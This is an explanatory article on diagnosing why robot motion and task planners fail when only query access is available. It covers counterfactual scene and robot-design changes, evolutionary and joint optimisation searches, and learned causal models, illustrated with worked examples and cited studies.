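# Explaining why a robot's planner failed when its gradients are unavailable

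## What counts as a planning failure, and why are gradients often missing?

A robot that moves on its own usually runs three kinds of software in sequence. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. The planner uses that description and a goal to choose the robot's path or actions. Control then drives the motors so the robot follows the plan.

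When a robot stands still in a corridor or reaches for the wrong cup, the fault may lie in its plan or in how it carried out the plan. *Guardian* (2025), a paper on detecting failures in robot manipulation, separates planning errors from execution errors. A planning error is a wrong breakdown of the task into steps, such as putting the cup into the cupboard before opening the door. An execution error is a step that the robot does not complete, for example because it drops the cup on the way.

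Planning failures are hard to understand from outside because a planner typically returns either a plan or a short failure notice. Often the only way to learn more is to change an input and run the planner again. Engineers call this deliberate change a perturbation. Someone has query access if they can run a planner on chosen inputs and see its outputs, but can't see its code or internal values.

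### Motion planners and task planners

A motion planner outputs a trajectory, a timed series of robot positions or joint angles. Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021), in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, state the problem compactly. A trajectory ξ assigns a configuration to each moment in time, and a configuration is the robot's position together with its joint angles and sometimes its forces or torques. Given a start and a goal, the planner has to

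minimise C[ξ] over ξ, subject to Hᵢ[ξ] ≤ 0 for every constraint Hᵢ in the set H.

The cost C is a number that is lower for better trajectories. In one experiment, it is the sum of squared distances between successive configurations, which favours short, smooth motion. Each constraint is a quantity that must not rise above zero, such as how deeply the robot's body overlaps an obstacle.

Most established motion planners belong to one of three families, which *How experts explain motion planner output* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues) describes for newcomers. Search-based planners divide the configuration space into discrete cells and look for a low-cost chain of cells from start to goal. The best-known example is A*. A heuristic, which is a quick estimate of the remaining cost, helps A* choose the next cell to try.

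Sampling-based planners draw configurations at random. *Motion Planning for Robotics* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a common one, RRT*, which grows a tree from the robot's starting position. In each round it draws a random point, finds the nearest node of the tree, takes a step from that node towards the point, and discards the step if it hits an obstacle. It also reconnects neighbouring nodes wherever that shortens the route.

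Trajectory optimisers begin with a complete guess, often a straight line, and adjust it numerically to lower the cost and meet the constraints.

Each family of planners tends to miss paths under different conditions. Sampling planners have trouble finding paths through narrow passages. Optimisers depend on the starting guess and can stop at a trajectory that no small change improves, even though a good one exists elsewhere. Search depends heavily on its heuristic once the robot has many joints, and it can miss a gap if its cells are too coarse. Some newer planners are neural networks, which learn by copying classical planners or by trial and error.

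A task planner outputs a sequence of symbolic actions, such as "open door, enter kitchen". Its input is usually two files written in the Planning Domain Definition Language. One lists the object types and available actions, and the other lists the specific objects, the initial state and the goal.

Large language models can now solve planning tasks too. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 newly generated tasks and checked every plan with a validation tool. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them. The strongest classical planner solved 234, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5 solved none. Earlier findings that language models cannot plan therefore no longer hold for tasks of this kind. However, the models do not guarantee that a plan they return is valid, or that they will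 find a valid plan when one exists.

Many robots combine the two levels, with a task planner above a motion planner. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) describes how this can fail on a two-armed robot. The task planner is symbolic and does not account for geometry, so a plan can pass every symbolic check and still fail at the motion planner because the arms would collide or an object is out of reach.

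### No path, a missed path or a bad plan

A round robot 0.60 m wide has two routes to its goal. A cabinet narrows one to 0.50 m, and a bin narrows the other to 0.35 m. The robot is too wide for either gap, and because it is round, turning sideways doesn't help. The problem is infeasible, meaning that no planner can solve it.

Pushing the cabinet back by 0.12 m widens the gap to 0.62 m, so a path exists with 1 cm to spare on each side. A sampling-based planner may still run out of time before finding it, because very few random configurations fall inside such a narrow passage. Besides the time limit, Brandão and colleagues list a poor starting guess and a poor heuristic among the reasons a planner can fail to find an existing path.

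Finally, if we widen both gaps to a metre, the planner returns a path, but it takes the long way round or passes very close to a glass door. The software reports no failure, so a person has to notice that the plan is bad. For task plans, *Guardian* lists five such faults: a wrong object, a wrong placement or state, a wrong order, a missing step, and steps that contradict each other.

From outside, a missing path and a missed path can look the same. Sampling-based planners usually come with a property that the literature calls probabilistic completeness. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, if Σ_q is the set of feasible paths found with q samples, and a path exists, then

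P(Σ_q ≠ ∅) → 1 as q → ∞.

This guarantee holds only as search time grows without bound. If the planner has found no path after ten seconds or ten minutes, the room may be blocked or the search may have been unlucky. A grid search that fails after trying every reachable cell shows that no path exists, but only on that grid.

The messages planners return do little to explain a failure. OMPL, the Open Motion Planning Library, has separate codes for a timeout, a problem the planner has judged infeasible, an invalid start, an invalid goal and a crash. It also lets programmers reduce the status to true or false. *ComputePathToPose Action*, the path-request interface in the widely used navigation package Nav2, has separate codes for a timeout, no valid path, and a start or goal inside an obstacle. For the robot between the cabinet and the bin, the appropriate code would be "no valid path", but none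 of the codes identifies the object in the way or how many centimetres the robot lacks. For robot arms, *MotionPlanResponse*, a standard message format in the Robot Operating System (ROS), holds a trajectory, the planning time and a single error code for the overall reason.

Whether a result counts as a failure also depends partly on the software interface. OMPL can return an approximate solution, a path that gets closer to the goal without reaching it, and this result evaluates to "true". MoveIt, which runs OMPL's planners on robot arms, reports the same result as a timeout or a planning failure, on the grounds that such a path is not suitable for execution. Anyone who re-runs a planner hundreds of times and counts successes needs to know which convention the count follows.

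### Explaining the problem or explaining the planner

If no path exists, a correct explanation concerns the problem itself, such as the robot's width, the positions of the cabinet and the bin, or the rule against collisions. That explanation would hold for any other planner. If a path exists but the planner missed it, the explanation has to concern the planner, for example its time limit or starting guess. Someone who confuses the two cases may waste effort moving furniture when the time limit was too short, or buying a faster computer when the gap is too narrow.

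Several researchers have made this distinction. When Brandão and colleagues sorted the explanations that experts gave them, the two largest groups were problem-centred and method-centred. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) separates explanations of the environment, the algorithm and the chosen sequence of decisions. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) surveys methods that change the planning task itself, for example to make an unsolvable task solvable. These methods produce counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the outcome to change.

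A counterfactual from a re-run planner can be true and still mislead. Suppose a sampling-based planner times out on the same 0.62 m gap, then succeeds after an engineer pushes the cabinet back another 0.30 m. The planner would have succeeded with the cabinet further back, but the cabinet did not block the route. The robot could already have passed, and a longer time limit might have worked just as well. Claiming that an obstacle blocked the route requires separate evidence that no path existed, such as a proof of infeasibility.

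A language model used as a planner can also fail because of how a task is worded. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every action, predicate and object name in their tasks with random strings, which kept the logical structure the same. The classical planners' results did not change, but GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved tasks to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 245 to 231. When a model solves a task with its ordinary names but fails with random ones, the underlying problem is no harder, so an explanation of the failure has to mention the wording.

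### Why the gradient is missing

A gradient measures how fast an output changes with each input or parameter. A helpful change is comparatively easy to find with a gradient, because it shows which inputs matter at the current point and which way to change them. Planners often lack gradients, for one reason or several at once.

One reason gradients are missing is that outsiders can't see the planner's code. A manufacturer may ship its planner as a compiled program or run it on its own servers, so outsiders see only inputs and outputs.

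Gradients can also be missing because of how many planners work internally. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues, 2019) considers solvers that take continuous numbers, such as the costs of the links in a road map, and return one of finitely many answers, such as a shortest path. A slight change in the costs usually leaves the shortest path the same, but occasionally switches it to a very different one. The answer is therefore piecewise constant, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't help in choosing a change to the input. Random sampling adds to the problem because two runs on the same input can end differently, so a difference between runs on two inputs may be due only to chance.

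The output itself can also hide everything of interest. Let x be the distance in metres by which somebody has pushed the cabinet back, and suppose a perfect planner that finds a path whenever one exists. Counting an exact fit as passable, its success flag is

s(x) = 0 if x < 0.10, and s(x) = 1 if x ≥ 0.10.

The derivative of s is zero on both sides of 0.10 and undefined at the jump. At the cabinet's present position it is zero, as it would be for an irrelevant object such as a ceiling lamp. The bin's flag also stays constant until the bin has moved 0.25 m. Small nudges don't help either, because the planner still fails with the cabinet 1 cm or 9 cm further back, and only a step of at least 10 cm shows that the cabinet matters.

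The underlying geometry is smooth. The robot lacks 0.60 − (0.50 + x) = 0.10 − x metres of width at the cabinet, and this shortfall shrinks steadily as x grows. An engineer could get a usable slope from a planner that reported the shortfall, but not from one that reports only success or failure. Information can also be lost between programs. In the two-armed robot system, a display panel showed the stage at which motion planning had failed, but other software could not read this information. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* describes a modified module that passes on the failed action, the arm involved and the collision or reach problem.

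A missing gradient is not always beyond repair. Vlastelica and colleagues build a substitute by calling the solver once more. Let w be the link costs, y(w) the path that the solver returns, and L a measure of how far that path is from the one somebody wants. The method forms new costs w′ = w + λ·dL/dy, which makes the unwanted links dearer, runs the solver on w′, and uses

−(1/λ)·[y(w) − y(w′)]

as the gradient. The number λ sets a trade-off: larger values give a useful slope over a wider region but follow the true function less closely. The authors trained neural networks this way around unmodified solvers, including Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm on maps from a video game.

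The method works only if the total cost is linear in the path, as it is when link costs add up, and if the user can set those costs. It also compares two returned paths by subtraction, so it cannot be used if the planner has returned only "no valid path".

Whether a planner has useful gradients and whether an outsider can see inside it are thus separate matters. All four combinations occur.

| | Useful gradients exist | Gradients are zero or undefined |
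|---|---|---|
| **Open to inspection** | A neural planner with published weights | An A* planner with published code |
| **Closed to outsiders** | A language model behind a company's interface | A vendor's compiled search planner |

Anyone can read the open A* planner's code and follow its search cell by cell, but differentiating its path with respect to the map gives zeros. For the closed language model, the company that runs it can calculate how the probability of each output word changes with the input, but its customers cannot.

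Access also comes in degrees. An accident investigator may have only the log of one failed run, with no way to repeat it. Query access allows new runs. Some interfaces show a little more. Gemini's, for example, let Corrêa and his co-authors read the model's reasoning text, though such text is neither the program nor a gradient. Full access covers code, weights and internal records such as the search tree. Methods that rely on re-running a planner need only query access, so they apply in every cell of the table. But they have no gradient to show which direction to move, so they have to find the 10 cm step with a gradient-free search that proposes candidates and compares results.

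### What people ask, and which answers they can get

Brandão and colleagues start from two questions that users ask motion planners: "why did you fail?" and "why trajectory A and not B?", where B is a trajectory the user expected. The second question can arise because the user has misjudged the situation, perhaps by overlooking that the robot is too wide for a passage, or because the planner has missed a better trajectory.

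Their taxonomy sorts the answers by what they refer to. The right-hand column below applies it to the robot with two routes.

| Answer refers to | Example |
|---|---|
| Cost | With both gaps wide open, the route past the bin costs less than the one past the cabinet. |
| Constraints | A plan would exist if the goal could lie on the near side of the cabinet. |
| Algorithm settings | With the gap at 0.62 m, a longer time limit would have produced a path. |
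| Robot design | A robot 0.50 m wide would fit past the cabinet. |
| Environment | With the cabinet 0.10 m further back, the robot would fit. |

Cost answers make sense only when both trajectories satisfy all the constraints, so they cannot explain why a planner found no trajectory. The taxonomy also includes a clarifying answer for users whose expected trajectory is impossible. To give this answer, the planner looks for a feasible trajectory close to the expected one and asks whether the user meant that one.

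Prototypes were tested on a simulated Toyota robot. In one case, an optimiser failed to reach a water tap, and the prototype reported that the problem would become feasible without the velocity limit and with the target moved 0.15 m. In another, the arm had to move from above a table to below it. Planning failed from a straight-line starting guess but succeeded from a random one. In a third, a sampling-based planner with a 10-second budget went round a table on the side the user had not expected. It found the expected route after about 30 seconds.

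Twenty-nine roboticists rated these explanations on a scale from 1 to 7, and the median was 6 for each method, compared with 4 for the failure reasons that their usual planners give. The comparison somewhat favors the new methods, because the experts judged their own planners from memory but judged the new explanations on four examples that the researchers had picked. The ratings also measure satisfaction, which is a weaker result than a correct diagnosis.

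The study of experts adds detail about what people want to know. Of its 31 respondents, 29 had at least a year's experience in motion planning, and all but one of those 29 were students or academics, whom the team reached through its own research contacts. The answers describe what developers need, and lay users may need something else. Brandão and colleagues report the same median experience as in the taxonomy paper, four years, and reactions to the same four problems, so the two papers probably surveyed the same people.

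Besides failure and unexpected motion, the experts named three more things that need explaining: why planning took so long, why the cost was not lower, and why one constraint conflicts with another. They also named causes that a simple taxonomy can miss, such as a software bug, approximate collision checking and chance. They mostly talked about the method when asked for the typical reasons for failure, but many cited features of the problem, such as clutter or an object that was not close enough, when asked which explanations would be useful.

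Several experts wanted deeper explanations. One objected to the time-budget answer because "runtime is usually a symptom, not a cause of the problem". For the 0.62 m gap, "the planner needed 30 seconds" is a shallow answer of this kind, and "the passage leaves 1 cm on each side" is closer to what the expert had in mind.

Seven of the 29 asked for explanations that people can act on. One suggested wording was that an object would have to be 2 cm closer for the robot to grasp it.

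## What change to the room or the robot would have let the planner succeed?

Someone with query access to the planner can change the scene, run the planner again, and look for the smallest change that lets it succeed. They can then tell the user, for example, that an object would have to be 2 cm closer.

Gigante, Leofante and Micheli note in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) that machine-learning researchers usually want a counterfactual to change the input as little as possible. For a robot's planner, the input is the scene and the desired output is a usable plan.

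### The nearest scene that works

Let e₀ be the real scene and e a changed one. The distance d(e, e₀) measures how much has changed, and the flag s(e) is 1 if the planner succeeds in e and 0 if it fails. The search looks for the scene e that minimises

d(e, e₀) + λ(1 − s(e)).

The number λ is a penalty for failure. If the user complains about a bad path, the flag s(e) can include the user's test, so that it is 1 only when the path stays at least half a metre from the glass door.

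In the room with two routes, two numbers describe a scene: the distance x by which someone pushes back the cabinet and the distance y by which they push back the bin. The total distance moved is d = |x| + |y|. Moving the cabinet 0.10 m gives a score of 0.10, and moving the bin 0.25 m gives 0.25. Leaving the room alone gives λ, because nothing has moved and the planner still fails. Moving the cabinet therefore has the lowest score, provided λ is larger than 0.10. With a smaller λ, leaving the room alone would score lowest.

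The same reasoning holds in any room. A failing scene scores at least λ, and a working scene scores exactly its distance. Once λ exceeds the distance to the nearest working scene, that scene has the lowest score.

A person chooses how to measure distance, and that choice can change the answer. Suppose the cabinet is full of books, so the engineer weights each centimetre it moves three times as heavily as a centimetre for the bin. The cabinet's move now has a distance of 0.30 and the bin's is still 0.25, so the search returns the bin's move. The planner behaves the same under either weighting. Someone also has to choose how many centimetres of sliding count as one degree of turning, because geometry does not determine this.

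*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of causal methods in robotics, stresses that counterfactual explanations should be actionable, meaning that the recipient can make the change, and that the altered state should be physically possible. In practice, the engineer lists which objects can move and how far, so that the search excludes changes such as moving a load-bearing wall or placing the cabinet inside it.

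Task planners use a symbolic description of the scene, so distance can be measured by counting edits. Gigante and colleagues start from a planning problem and a set of permitted changes to its initial state, actions or goal. They then look for the fewest changes that produce a problem with at least one plan acceptable to the user. In their example, a truck, some meat and some coffee are at a depot, but the only driver is at a coffee shop and has no way to walk to the truck, so no plan exists. If the driver starts at the depot instead, a six-step plan delivers everything.

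They also prove that finding such a change is often no harder, in computational complexity, than finding a plan for the original problem. Their method needs the symbolic description but not the planner's code. It checks whether any acceptable plan exists, so it explains what is wrong with the problem, but a particular planner might still fail on the changed version.

### An evolutionary search, round by round

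Motion planning has no short list of edits to try, because a cabinet can move by any distance. An evolutionary algorithm can still search the possible edits by keeping the best candidates from each round and varying them to make the next. Here is how it could run in the two-route room, with λ = 1 and a planner that finds a path whenever one exists.

In the first round, the program makes 20 copies of the real scene and shifts the cabinet and the bin in each copy by random amounts, typically around 15 cm. It then runs the planner on every copy and calculates the scores. Five of the 20 might look like this:

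| Candidate | Cabinet moved | Bin moved | Planner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 m | 0.05 m | fails | 1.07 |
| B | 0.31 m | 0.08 m | succeeds | 0.39 |
| C | 0.04 m | 0.29 m | succeeds | 0.33 |
| D | 0.16 m | 0.12 m | succeeds | 0.28 |
| E | 0.08 m | 0.22 m | fails | 1.30 |

Candidate E has the worst score although it comes within 2 cm of opening one route and 3 cm of opening the other. The flag has the same value for a near miss as for any other failure, so E's score includes the penalty for everything it moved but no reward for coming close.

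The program keeps only the best few candidates, here D, C and B, and makes 20 new scenes from them in the second round. It shifts their objects by smaller random amounts, sometimes takes the cabinet from one candidate and the bin from another, and sometimes returns an object to its original position. One scene made from D might have the cabinet at 0.14 m and the bin back in its original position, for a score of 0.14. Over the following rounds, the cabinet moves back towards 0.10 m. Any scene with the cabinet below 0.10 m fails, scores above 1 and drops out.

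The search depends heavily on the size of the first shifts. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 cm, about 29% of the candidates open one of the routes, so a batch of 20 contains about six successes. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is only about 37%, and with 2 cm it is practically zero. When every candidate fails, the formula favours the ones that moved least, so the search contracts towards the real room, where it gains no information.

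One simple remedy is for the program to enlarge its shifts until some candidate succeeds. Another is to start from a scene that certainly works, such as the room without the cabinet and the bin, and move the objects back towards their original places.

The search can also settle on the wrong object. Descendants of candidate C improve until the bin has moved exactly 0.25 m. After that, a small shift of the cabinet makes the total change larger without opening another route. A single new scene would be better only if it moved the cabinet at least 10 cm and brought the bin back by more than the cabinet moved. If C's descendants have crowded out D's by then, the program will probably report the bin. Moving the bin does open a route, but it is not the smallest change that would.

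Sun, Jordana and colleagues note this weakness in *Consensus-based Optimization (CBO)*, where they describe most existing gradient-free methods, including CMA-ES, as "local in nature". CMA-ES is a popular evolutionary algorithm that draws each batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves the distribution towards the best ones. Running several searches from different starting points helps, and so does reporting every distinct answer they find.

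Once only one object remains out of place, repeatedly halving the range of possible positions is quicker than further evolution. If the planner fails with the cabinet at 0 and succeeds at 0.16 m, the engineer tries 0.08 m, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the switch from failure to success. Five runs locate the threshold to within 5 mm. This method assumes that moving the cabinet further never makes things worse, which is false if the cabinet starts to block another doorway.

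### Planners that give different answers on different runs

A sampling-based planner may fail in a scene where it would succeed on the next attempt. Suppose it finds the way through a narrow gap in 30% of runs. A search that runs the planner once per scene will reject this scene 70% of the time. If the search runs the planner five times per scene and accepts any scene with at least one success, the chance of rejecting this one falls to about 17%.

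Luck can also make a bad scene look good. Suppose the search tries 20 scenes once each, and the planner has only a 5% chance of succeeding in any of them. The chance of at least one success is about 64%, and the search will record that scene as its new best. An engineer should rerun the planner several times on the final scene before reporting it as the answer.

The number of successful runs to require depends on what the explanation is about. One success is enough to show that a path exists in the changed room, because the engineer can check the returned path for collisions. To explain when this planner can be relied on, the engineer needs its success rate over repeated runs.

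If the success rate replaces s(e) in the formula, the search can recommend a larger change than the robot needs. Suppose the planner succeeds in 30% of runs with the cabinet 0.12 m back and in 95% with it 0.42 m back. With λ = 1, the first scene scores 0.12 + 0.70 = 0.82 and the second 0.42 + 0.05 = 0.47. The search would recommend moving the cabinet 0.42 m, although the robot fits after 0.10 m. Most of that distance would reflect the planner's difficulty with narrow gaps. A fixed threshold, such as "at least four successes in five runs", makes the standard explicit but still doesn't separate the obstacle's effect from the planner's.

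### Moving as few objects as possible

People usually prefer "move the cabinet" to a list of twelve small adjustments, and the distance measure affects which they get. Suppose the cabinet faced a movable shelf instead of a wall, and the gap between them was 10 cm too narrow. Under the sum of squared distances, moving both by 5 cm gives 0.005 m² and moving one by 10 cm gives 0.01 m², so the search would move both. Under the plain sum, the two options tie at 0.10 m. Adding a fixed penalty for every object moved breaks the tie in favour of moving one.

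A search can also ignore distances and consider only which objects to remove. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) do this for a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. They treat the system as a black box and record only how each run ends. They call a set of obstacles a "necessary explanation" if removing the whole set changes the outcome but removing only part of it does not.

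In their illustration, the car hits obstacle 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone changes nothing, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are enough to produce the same crash. Removing both 1 and 3 changes the outcome, so together they form a necessary explanation. An engineer who tested the removal of each obstacle separately would have missed this pair.

Checking every combination of obstacles soon takes too long. Twenty obstacles have more than a million subsets, which would take about 24 days to check at 2 seconds a run. Yaacov and colleagues therefore use an approximation based on each obstacle's degree of responsibility for the outcome. In tests on two driving simulators, they report a higher success rate and less computing time than earlier methods for avoiding failures.

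Their definition requires only that the system no longer fails in the same way. A car that misses obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 7 would meet it, so anyone using the method for repairs has to check that the new run succeeds. Removing objects also doesn't show how far each one would need to move. In the two-route room, removing either the cabinet or the bin works, but the cabinet needs to move less than half as far as the bin.

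### What the search costs

An evolutionary search with 20 candidates per round and 50 rounds runs the planner 1,000 times. At 2 seconds a run, that takes about 33 minutes. Running every scene five times to allow for chance increases the time to about 2 hours and 47 minutes. If the engineer can run 20 copies of the planner in parallel, the search with one run per scene takes 100 seconds, but a manufacturer's licence or a real robot's onboard computer may not allow that.

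Failed runs often take longer than successful ones, because a sampling-based planner stops as soon as it finds a path but uses its whole time limit when it doesn't. With a 10-second limit and 600 failures among the 1,000 runs, the failures alone take 100 minutes.

An evolutionary algorithm is hardly necessary for two objects that each move along one line. Trying every combination of 21 positions for each, from 0 to 1 m in steps of 5 cm, takes 441 runs, or about 15 minutes. With ten objects, the same grid has about 17 trillion scenes and would take roughly a million years. Real furniture can also slide in two directions and turn, so each object has three values to search instead of one.

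Engineers who design rooms and workstations for robots face the same computational burden. *Optimizing the Design of Robot Environments via Interleaved Optimization and White-Box Motion-Planning* places a planner inside a gradient-free search over possible environments, where planning is expected to take up most of the computing time. To reduce that time, it proposes letting the outer search restrict the work of the inner, graph-based planner. This helps only people with access to the planner's internals, because with query access alone, every candidate environment requires a full planning run.

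### Optimising the path and the furniture together

Qualitative advice about furniture is of little use if someone must wait half an hour for it beside a stationary robot. Liu and Brandão's *Generating Environment-based Explanations of Motion Planner Failure* (2024) presents two methods that identify which objects caused a failure and how their positions should change to make the problem feasible. Their summary of the results appears in *Explainable robotics*, Civic and Responsible AI's list of research publications.

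Liu and Brandão consider one method, which uses evolutionary optimisation, well suited to explaining sampling-based planners. They also recommend it for optimisation-based planners when speed doesn't matter, such as when developers are debugging a failure afterwards. The other method adjusts the trajectory and the environment together in one continuous optimisation. It was 4,000 times faster but succeeded slightly less often, and they find it more attractive for interactive use. At that ratio, a 33-minute search would take half a second, but the ratio in other settings would depend on how long each planner run takes and how many runs the evolutionary search needs.

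The speed comes from having a slope to follow. Using the earlier notation, with ξ for the trajectory, C for its cost and Hᵢ for the constraints, a joint problem of this general kind is to

minimise d(e, e₀) + αC[ξ] over e and ξ, subject to Hᵢ[ξ, e] ≤ 0 for every i.

The number α sets how much a smooth, short path matters compared with keeping the furniture in place. The constraints now depend on the scene as well as the trajectory, so the optimiser can remove a collision by bending the path, moving the cabinet, or both.

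For a path past the cabinet, the important constraint is that the missing width must not be positive: 0.10 − x ≤ 0. One standard way to handle a constraint is to turn it into a penalty. The optimiser could, for example, minimise

x² + ρ·max(0, 0.10 − x)²,

where ρ is a large number. At the cabinet's present position, x = 0, the slope of this expression is −0.2ρ. The success flag's slope there is zero. A negative slope means that pushing the cabinet back lowers the score, so the optimiser knows which way to go before any candidate has succeeded.

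Setting the slope to zero gives the minimum at x = 0.10ρ/(1 + ρ). For ρ = 100 this is 0.099 m, which leaves the gap 1 mm too narrow. Optimisers usually deal with this by raising ρ in stages, but a suggested change can still fall just short of a working one. The method can also stop at the wrong object, as the evolutionary search can. If the first guess at a trajectory runs past the bin, small adjustments may end with the bin moved 0.25 m and never reach the other route.

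Older work on movable obstacles uses the same geometry in two steps. *Minimum Displacement Motion Planning for Movable Obstacles* (2022) first finds a path that overlaps the obstacles as little as possible, then shifts them step by step until the path is clear. In the two-route room, the overlap would be 10 cm at the cabinet and 25 cm at the bin, so the first step would favour the cabinet route. Researchers call the general task minimum constraint displacement. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) points out that solving this task does not in itself prove that the original room was impassable.

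All these methods need a model of the robot's shape, the obstacles and the collisions between them, and joint optimisation needs that model to be differentiable. A closed planner does not provide one. An engineer can build one from the robot's dimensions and a map, but the optimisation then never calls the closed planner. The result explains only the engineer's model of the problem, so the engineer still has to test the suggested change with the real planner.

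That last run can fail unexpectedly. Suppose the manufacturer's planner has an undocumented 5 cm clearance on each side of the robot. It treats the 0.60 m robot as 0.70 m wide, so the cabinet has to move 0.20 m. Joint optimisation with the true width suggests moving it 0.10 m, and the real planner still fails. An evolutionary search that runs the real planner finds the 0.20 m move.

The 10 cm between the two answers comes from the planner, and running it again with a longer time limit can help to find out why. The extra time makes no difference if the planner has a hidden safety margin, but it should let the planner succeed with the cabinet closer to its original place if the only problem was sampling a narrow gap.

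The two approaches therefore work well in sequence. Joint optimisation proposes a change in a fraction of a second, and a short gradient-free search then corrects it by testing nearby changes with the real planner. Twenty runs of the planner would take 40 seconds.

### Changing the robot instead

Whether a room is passable depends on the robot. *PoliMop* (2026), a paper on motion planning for robots with different learned movement skills, tests this in simulation with a wheeled car, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Every combination of robot and skill succeeded on flat ground. To reach one raised platform, the wheeled robot had to take a longer route over a ramp, while the humanoid could climb the stairs.

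The same paper compares planning with and without alterations to three scenes, one of which required a robot to stack three blocks into a staircase. Without the alterations, no robot reached the goal in any run within 30,000 iterations of a sampling-based planner. With them, every tested combination of robot and scene succeeded in all five runs. The researchers prescribed the alterations in advance, so the test shows that changing a scene can turn consistent failure into consistent success, but it does not test whether a search could find the change.

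The counterfactual formula works for the robot too. The room e₀ stays fixed, and the search varies the robot's design r, starting from the real design r₀:

minimise d(r, r₀) + λ(1 − s(r, e₀)).

The smallest change to the round robot that would have let the planner succeed is making it 10 cm narrower. This is the same distance as before, but a care worker who can push a cabinet can't make the robot narrower. A manufacturer would have to build a narrower one, or a buyer would have to choose another model.

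*Robot Arms Too Short?* (Wu and Brandão, 2025) applies this idea to robot arms. When a planner can't find a feasible solution, the method computes a minimum change to the robot's design that would let it complete the task. It presents this change as an explanation of the form "robot links X are not long enough", where a link is a rigid segment between two joints. According to Civic and Responsible AI, Wu and Brandão also compared these explanations with other methods in a user study.

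An arm with links of 0.40 m and 0.30 m can reach 0.70 m when straight, so it cannot reach a cup 0.78 m away. Lengthening either link by 8 cm would bring the cup within reach. Both designs are equally close to the original, so the search needs another criterion to choose between them. An obstacle can provide one. For example, a longer forearm might not have room to fold behind a shelf, while a longer upper arm would still clear it.

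Testing a change to the robot's design requires more of the planner than testing a change to the furniture, because the planner has to accept a description of a robot that doesn't exist. This is easy with the many research planners that read the robot's dimensions from a file. If the manufacturer has built the dimensions into a closed program, outsiders can't test a redesigned robot on it and have to use a model of their own.

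### Searching a learned model of success

The searches described so far start over with each new failure. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, do most of the computation in advance. They simulate a task many thousands of times, learn which conditions lead to success, and then search the learned model whenever something goes wrong. Their robots fail during execution, for example when a cube bounces off the one beneath it, so the paper doesn't test explanations of planner failures. The method could still apply to a planner if success were defined as the planner returning a path instead of the cube staying on top.

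In the first experiment, a robot drops one 5 cm cube onto another. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro simulated 20,000 drops with random sideways and front-to-back offsets, drop heights and colours for both cubes. They divided each offset into five intervals and the height into seven, then learned a causal Bayesian network from the results. The network consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of how likely each effect is under each combination of causes.

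The learned network had arrows to success from both offsets and the height, but none from the colours. The researchers had set the conditions at random, so a hidden third factor was unlikely to explain a link between a condition and success.

When a real drop fails, the program finds the intervals that match it and starts a breadth-first search from that state. Each step changes the interval of one variable. The program checks all the states one step away, then those two steps away, and so on, until it finds one for which the network predicts a success probability above 0.8. The explanation is the difference between that state and the failed one.

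In one example, the robot dropped the cube from 8 cm up and 2 cm too far forward, where the predicted chance of success was zero. The search found a state with a lower drop and a smaller offset, where the predicted chance was 0.85. The explanation was that the robot had stacked the cube too high and too far to the front.

Another example has two correct answers. The cube fell from 5 cm with a sideways offset of 1.5 cm. Lowering the drop by one interval raises the predicted success from 0.58 to 0.91, but moving the cube sideways by one interval would also have been enough. Both states are one step away, so the program reports whichever it checks first, which depends on the order in which someone listed the variables. It checked the height first and explained that the robot had stacked the cube too high. If the sideways offset had been listed before the height, the program would have given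 the offset as the reason for the same failure.

Both changes are one interval away, but the cube has to start only 0.5 cm lower to reach the next height interval, while it has to move 0.9 cm to reach the next sideways interval. A search that measured distance in centimetres would choose the height change whichever it checked first. A finer distance measure can therefore break some ties, but not all of them, and a program should report both answers when they are equally close.

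The 0.8 threshold also affects what counts as a failure worth explaining. With a predicted success of 0.58, the original drop should work more often than not, so it failed partly by chance, which the explanation leaves out.

Learning the model takes 20,000 simulated planner runs, as many as 20 evolutionary searches of 1,000 runs each. At 2 seconds a run, that would take about 11 hours on one computer. After that, each explanation needs only table look-ups. This makes the method much better suited to problems a robot meets every day than to a one-off failure in an unfamiliar room.

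The looked-up probabilities are predictions, however, and the program doesn't repeat the task to check them. The three variables that matter have 175 combinations of intervals, so each probability is estimated from an average of about 114 simulated drops. Sampling error alone makes a probability of 0.85 uncertain by about 3 percentage points in either direction.

Differences between simulation and reality matter more. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested the model with 180 drops on each of two real robots. Its predicted probabilities scored 71% and 69% for agreement with the measured ones. On the real robots, success began to fall at drop heights of about 2 cm or 3.5 cm, lower than in simulation. The recommended height in the example with two answers is 3.2 to 4.5 cm, so a real cube dropped from there might still fall off.

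A second experiment, in which a robot dropped a ball into plates, bowls and glasses, used 800,000 simulated drops and scored 72% on a real robot. A container's height and width both depend on its type and scale, so a search that changes one variable at a time could propose a combination of height and width that matches no container in the simulation, unless someone rules it out. The learning program could not determine the direction of four arrows in the network, so the researchers set them by hand.

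*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) builds the causal model from the robot's behaviour tree, a branching diagram of conditions and actions that controls the robot. The tree already specifies which conditions lead to which decisions, so the model doesn't have to be learned from simulated runs. This method requires access to the tree, which an outsider with only query access doesn't have.

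## Which rule, goal or setting blocked the plan, and was any plan possible?

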